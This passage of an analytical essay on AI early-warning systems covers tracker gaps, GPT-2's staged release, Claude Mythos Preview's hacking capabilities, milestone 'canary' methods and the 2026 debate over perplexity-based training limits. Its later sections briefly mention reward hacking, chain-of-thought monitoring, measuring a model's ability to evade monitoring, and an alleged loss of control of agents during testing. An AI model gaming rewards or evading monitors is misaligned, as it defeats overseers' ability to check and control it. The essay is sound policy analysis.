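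EFF's entries for one-shot learning and for a single system that solves many problems were blank. If volunteers had kept the notebook going, they would have seen scores improve on LAMBADA and Penn Treebank. They might have overlooked another useful chart, for character-by-character text prediction, because EFF had marked that problem as solved at 1.31 bits per character. GPT-2 reached 0.93 on the same collection of Wikipedia text. The GPT models depended on this further improvement, which had looked unimportant once machines matched people at predicting text.

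In 2020, a reader of the 2016 survey would have thought that AI's progress in language was roughly on schedule, with even odds that AI could write a good history essay by 2023 and simple Python programs by 2026. The survey asked about each milestone separately, so the answers could not show that one kind of model might reach several at once. In Levermore's scoring, five of the six milestones that the experts most underestimated involved language or code.

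OpenAI's compute trend gave the most misleading signal. In a network like GPT-3, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiply-add for every token, a word or piece of a word. With OpenAI's own counting method, the calculation is:

175 billion parameters × 2 × 3 × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

GPT-3's training compute was only about twice OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, which came out 31 months earlier. Doubling every 3.4 months would have produced an increase of more than 500 times over that period, so GPT-3 looked like a slowdown on the compute chart.

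OpenAI had expected the improvement, forecasting in its GPT-2 announcement that performance on these tasks would rise with more computation and data. Outsiders were still surprised. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the record of a workshop on GPT-3, notes that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more training text.

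The trackers recorded hardly anything about misuse or loss of control. EFF's entries on both were blank, and the survey asked only in general terms about a disastrous outcome. In the AI Index's 2018 edition, the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked for measures of how armed forces were developing and using AI, but the technical chapter of the 2019 edition had none.

### The warning about GPT-2

The best-known public warning of these years came from OpenAI, GPT-2's developer. When it announced the model in February 2019, it declined to release the full version because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. It released a version about 8% of the size instead.

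The warning about GPT-2 came from reading what it wrote. On familiar topics it produced a reasonable passage about half the time, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. The announcement listed ten record scores, but none measured how convincing a page of invented text was. No indicator had crossed a threshold, so a tracker with all ten scores would have had no particular reason to raise an alarm.

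Some of the people involved in the announcement had worked on the tracking projects. Clark, Brundage and Amodei co-wrote it, and Calo, the law professor who had doubted that officials needed detailed measurements of AI, commented on a draft. The company urged governments to consider monitoring AI's effects on society and to "measure the progression in the capabilities of such systems".

Researchers disagreed about whether OpenAI's caution was justified. Critics accused it of exaggerating the danger and preventing others from checking its work. Some pointed out that Photoshop had already made fakes possible. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

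In May 2019 OpenAI switched to a "staged release", publishing larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time and sharing the largest with selected researchers. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI reported that August that it had found no malicious use of the released versions, and that its research partners had confirmed GPT-2's writing could be as credible as *New York Times* articles. Five other groups had already replicated the full model. OpenAI released that version in November and, as MIT Technology Review reported, judged both the staged release and the partnerships worth repeating.

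The lack of misuse doesn't settle the dispute, because we would expect it whether the danger was exaggerated or the most dangerous version was out of reach. The replications show that withholding the model gave society about six months at most before others had one like it. That was long enough to study how well people and software could detect machine-written text, but probably too short to build much of a defence. The delay also had few downsides, which makes it easier to defend even if the danger was small. But it depended on the developer choosing to warn people about its own product.

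### Hacking gets a trend line

By 2026 there were many series of results for automated hacking, another of EFF's blank entries. The British government's AI Security Institute has tracked these abilities since 2023 with progressively harder tests, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The institute found the model more capable than earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many stages.

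Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and drew a trend line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

That index mostly measures how well a model can exploit a software flaw that somebody has already found. Attackers also have to find flaws, and Epoch AI was much less sure about progress in that skill because every benchmark for it was saturated. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so some of the rise may have come from more searching. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite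 security researchers. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The exploitation result has weaknesses too. Many of its scores come from developers' own documents, and some tests allow one attempt while others allow up to 16. Several benchmarks people first used to compare the two models, including Cybench, were nearly saturated. An early version of Mythos Preview had also scored much like GPT-5.5, which misled some sceptics about the version Anthropic gave to its partners. Newer, harder benchmarks made the gap between the two models visible.

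Epoch AI published this estimate nine weeks after Anthropic announced the model, so it gave no advance notice of the jump. Even with the same trend line beforehand, defenders would have expected this level of skill around November 2026, seven months too late. They gained useful time because Anthropic restricted the model. If other developers kept to the trend, organisations with early access had until about November to repair their software before rival models caught up. A rival two or three months ahead of the trend, as GPT-5.5 was, would catch up by August or September. These defenders therefore had roughly four to seven months, well short of the one or two years' notice Gillula had expected in 2016. Epoch AI expected that once such abilities became widely available, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster than before.

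## Plans that joined monitoring to a response, 2016 to 2026

The defenders had those few months only because Anthropic chose to hold back its model, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 seven years earlier. Between 2016 and 2026, officials and researchers proposed more deliberate arrangements, in which one group would monitor AI progress and report to another that was ready to respond. The earliest proposal dates from about the time the trackers began.

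### The White House report of 2016

In October 2016, near the end of Barack Obama's presidency, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. That May, the Council had set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI, with members from seven White House offices and 20 departments and agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. The subcommittee's duties included watching for "the arrival of important technology milestones in the development of AI".

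Three of the Council's recommendations would have turned this duty into something like a warning system:

- The subcommittee should report regularly to the administration's senior leaders on the state of AI, especially on milestones, and revise its list of milestones as expert opinion changed.
- The government should follow AI in other countries, again with an eye to milestones. The executive summary explains that it needed "early warning of important changes arising elsewhere" in case American policy had to change.
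- Companies should keep the government informed of their general progress, including whether they were likely to reach a milestone soon.

The last of these went further than the trackers, which all worked from published results. A company that told officials what it expected to achieve in the next year would have given them lead time. The Council also warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive. By 2025, average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index were falling.

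The Council had asked researchers which milestones would suggest that general AI was getting close. Some suggested a single system that could handle a wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that did all the housework. Others suggested one method that could do what had previously taken several, or a solution to a specific problem such as transfer learning, in which a program applies what it learned on one task to another. None of these milestones had a test or a score. But within four years GPT-3 went a long way towards the second and third, at least for language, and a subcommittee using this list would have had progress to report in the summer of 2020.

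Little of the plan seems to have happened in public. The subcommittee continued after the administration ended and supported a Select Committee on AI, set up in 2018, which focused mainly on research funding and American leadership. The subcommittee does not appear to have published a list of milestones, and any briefings to senior officials would have been private. Companies came closest to reporting their progress to the government under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered large training runs and lasted 15 months.

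The Council recommended a warning system but made it easy to neglect by suggesting that the event was decades away. In the covering letter, two of Obama's science and technology advisers called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) highlighted the Council's view that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy". By comparison, the researchers whom Grace surveyed that year gave high-level machine intelligence, on average, a 10% chance of arriving within nine years.

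### Choosing which milestones to watch

The Council left open which milestones mattered most, and projects that tracked AI progress had the same problem on a larger scale. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge proposed a method for choosing. The title refers to the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. They complained that expert surveys show when people expect an advance, but not why they disagree or what would change their minds. They added that tracking projects make no systematic attempt to work out which of their measures matter most for preparing for a transformative change, although nobody has time to watch them all.

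Their method begins with an event that people want to be warned about:

1. Ask experts what would have to happen before the event could occur. Each answer is a milestone.
2. Have the experts draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each milestone to the ones it helps to make possible.
3. Find the milestones that many others depend on. These are the canaries.

One of their two illustrations concerns the manipulation of elections. An organiser would first interview people who run online influence campaigns about what limits them. Suppose the answer is that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. The organiser would then bring together specialists in language technology and in how people acquire language, who would list the abilities that a convincing bot needs and draw the arrows between them. An invented and much simplified graph might look like this:

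| Milestone | Leads directly to | Later milestones that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Learn a new writing task from a few examples | B and C | 4 |
| B. Imitate how a particular group talks | D | 2 |
| C. Fit an argument to one person's opinions | D | 2 |
| D. Keep a stranger talking without seeming to be a bot | E | 1 |
| E. Run a persuasive campaign with very few staff | – | 0 |

Milestone A is the canary by Cremer and Whittlestone's rule, because everything else depends on it. But every path also runs through D, and a government might reasonably prefer to watch D instead. A gives the longest notice but also the most false alarms, because a program that learns quickly from examples has thousands of harmless uses. D is much stronger evidence of the danger but leaves less time to respond.

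The method assumes that abilities arrive in sequence. Cremer and Whittlestone support this with examples from human evolution and from AI, where training networks of many layers led to fast progress in recognising images, translating and transcribing speech. The ImageNet results fit this pattern, since object detection improved in the years after the 2012 breakthrough in classification. Later results fit it less well. GPT-3 gained several language abilities at once from being made larger, and AI went from the Putnam competition to research-level theorems in under a year, when experts had expected this to take 15 years. If one general method advances every milestone in the graph together, a canary may come only months before the disaster it is meant to warn of.

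The graph's accuracy also depends on the judgment of the people who draw it. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were badly wrong about mathematics, and their graph would probably have made publishable theorems depend on many milestones that turned out not to matter. Still, a wrong arrow is more useful than a wrong date, because others can see the reasoning behind it and correct it.

Cremer and Whittlestone wanted the warning to go to the public. They worried that a few governments, defence agencies and large companies would decide how AI develops, and they hoped that early notice would leave time for citizens' juries, deliberative polls and similar exercises in which ordinary people help to judge a technology. The best canaries would therefore point to uses of AI that are near enough to influence but not yet doing harm. Warning the public in this way is attractive but slow, since a citizens'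 jury needs time to recruit, inform and consult its members. Cremer and Whittlestone called the method a prototype and left it loosely specified so that others could adapt it.

### A monitoring service inside government

Later in 2021, Whittlestone and Jack Clark, who had helped found both the AI Index and Anthropic, published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They argued that lawmaking is too slow for AI and that governments lack the information to speed it up. They proposed that governments invest in measuring AI themselves, continuously and as a routine part of their work.

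The measurements would cover what AI systems can do and what effects they have in use. Officials could then steer AI towards uses that benefit society and the economy, and would learn sooner about harmful products or strategically important new abilities. Whittlestone and Clark suggested that governments start with pilot projects, such as analysing research publications, running contests in areas that matter to policy, or paying for better tests where existing ones are poor. EFF's notebook had been a similar effort run by volunteers, and it ended when they stopped working on it.

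The five questions bring out how differently these three plans are built.

| Question | White House, 2016 | *Artificial Canaries*, 2021 | Whittlestone and Clark, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it watch? | Milestones, at home and abroad | Milestones on which many others depend | Abilities of AI systems and their effects in use |
| How early does that move? | Before the event, if companies report what they expect | Before the event, if abilities arrive in sequence | Abilities move before harm, effects only after it |
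| What level counts as a warning? | A milestone on the subcommittee's list | The chosen canary | None fixed in advance |
| Who hears? | Senior officials | The public | Government departments |
| What do they do? | Change policy if necessary | Debate the technology and demand rules | Investigate, fund or regulate |

The bottom row of the table is vague in every column. Whittlestone and Clark's plan at least has a working successor in Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested advanced models since 2023, including Claude Mythos Preview. But the institute is not a regulator and cannot order a company to act on its findings.

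### Perplexity as a limit

The proposals of November 2026 are unusually specific about the response, which is to stop, but vague about who should receive the warning.

Pachocki thinks today's AI comes from one simple process, training a program to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. In his view, most other techniques only use the intelligence that this process creates. If he is right, perplexity, which measures how well the program predicts, tracks the source of new abilities. EFF charted perplexity in 2017 as one of more than a hundred metrics.

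OpenAI measures it on code from its own files, which it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. They are logarithms of perplexity, also called the loss. The last column converts them back to perplexity, assuming they are natural logarithms.

| Point on OpenAI's chart | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
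| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | about 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Nobody could have guessed from a perplexity of 2.1 that major results in mathematics would follow. Yudkowsky said that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

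Pachocki accepts this. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he writes that he does not know what the next abilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them. The main attraction of a limit on perplexity is that it would apply to all dangers, including those nobody has thought of. EFF's blank entries showed that a specific test cannot warn of these.

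He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second program reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers and looks for signs of trouble. He expects current ways of checking models to work less well as the models improve. He does not give a number for the first limit.

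Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, gave the idea the company's backing on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), they also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the two principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair to the principles, which would allow any level of ability as long as the safeguards kept up, but it is too harsh on the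 proposal as a whole, because a promise to stop at an agreed number could bind a company.

### How much time the trend allows

Cotra and Denain fitted a line to OpenAI's figures that bends in February 2026, when the yearly fall in the loss increases about sevenfold, from 0.022 to 0.156. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, and the fit leaves out OpenAI's internal model.

The difference between the two rates determines how much time there is to act on Pachocki's proposal. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70, the top of his range, would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. Reaching 0.68, the bottom of the range, would take about six months at the new rate, counting from a model that already existed when he wrote. In that time the companies would have to agree on a limit, decide how to measure it and build the better monitoring that would entitle them to go past it.

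The new rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training, for about two years. Brockman had described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this account, the steep stretch is mostly a company catching up, and the line should flatten when the backlog runs out. The explanation is plausible and fits the dates. If it is right, a stalled company can cover several years of the old trend in a few months, which is a problem for a warning system that relies on the trend.

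Some of the bend might come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact. OpenAI admits that its test text is small, and it changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reported these doubts in Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

Broader measures of ability do not show the same change in trend. The Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) covers a December 5 research note in which METR's researchers suggest an explanation. Models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so how well they predict and how well they perform could improve by different amounts. The researchers offered this as a hypothesis, and the note received less review than METR's usual reports. Until someone settles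 the question, an official who saw the loss fall sharply while the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at a steadier pace would not know which measure to rely on.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

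The first is that it is incomplete. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for good answers and teach it to solve problems and write code. Perplexity does not measure the effect of this training. Kaplan's examples are OpenAI's own models. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) gives a second pair from his post. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

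OpenAI's chart supports him over a longer period. Mowshowitz noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on it, and that the main exception between them was the larger GPT-4.5. During those years, reasoning models arrived and progress on the Epoch index sped up. An alarm based only on perplexity might have gone off for GPT-4.5, but it would have missed the gains from reasoning.

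Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured how much this gap matters by comparing open-weight models that had equal perplexity but different dates. Their scores on the Epoch index still rose 52% as fast as the record for all open-weight models, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would cut the index's recent growth from 14 points a year to about seven. Ivanov doubts that the figure transfers neatly, and it probably overstates how much a cap would slow progress, because companies would put the money they could no longer spend on pretraining into other ways of improving their models.

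The second drawback Kaplan gives is that the number is easy to game. A company could change its training in a way that worsened the loss without making the model worse. Zach Stein-Perlman made the same complaint in a reply to Davidmanheim, but Davidmanheim thought perplexity would still be harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

Honest companies would have trouble too, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose that two models find a 1,000-word passage equally predictable, with a total loss of 1,300. If the first company's system cuts the passage into 1,300 tokens, the loss is 1.0 per token. If the second's cuts it into 1,700, the loss is 0.76, and its model would seem to belong with the one that solved open problems. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored the difference would catch its models early. Several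 OpenAI employees answered that this is not hard to adjust for. The arithmetic is easy, since one can divide by characters instead, as the Hutter Prize did in EFF's notebook. A harder problem is that each company tests on its own private code. Test text in the training data had spoiled several of GPT-3's tests, and keeping the code private avoids this, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement.

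The third drawback is that a limit would distort what companies do. If they may not improve pretraining, they will do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. It can lead to reward hacking, one of the problems for which EFF had no metric. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, and reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how any limit is set, but the argument does not depend on that interest. OpenAI's history since GPT-4 is a fair example of a company turning to reinforcement learning when pretraining stops yielding much.

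Pachocki wrote "perplexity and other measurements", so the two scientists agree more than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would add measurements of a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

### Who reads the gauge

A limit of this kind would do better than the earlier plans on two of the five questions. It would give an early signal, because a developer knows a model's perplexity at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning and release. A limit on perplexity also accounts for better algorithms, which a limit on computation does not. The response is clear, because a company that reached the limit would have to stop.

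The plans still lack a threshold and anyone outside the companies to receive the warning. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier or a government overseer. The company that trains a model would measure the model's perplexity on text that only the company can see, and would lose money by reporting that the model had reached the limit. Kaplan's reply does include outsiders, both evaluators who work inside the laboratories and independent testers, and he thinks that scrutiny by regulators might discourage gaming. So far, governments have been more visible in court. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times during testing. Perplexity does not measure how a model behaves, so it would not have detected any of these alleged incidents. Kaplan's proposed measure of monitoring evasion is closer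 to the kind of behavior described in the lawsuit.

Stein-Perlman doubts the response as well. Researchers would keep discovering better methods during a pause, so the next model might be much more capable than the last. He also knows of no way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. He would rather cap computation or delay the use of new models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a delay of that sort, and Kaplan thinks his extra measures would fit with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would create lead time without anyone having to predict what the model can do, though less than the four to seven months that defenders had with Claude Mythos Preview.
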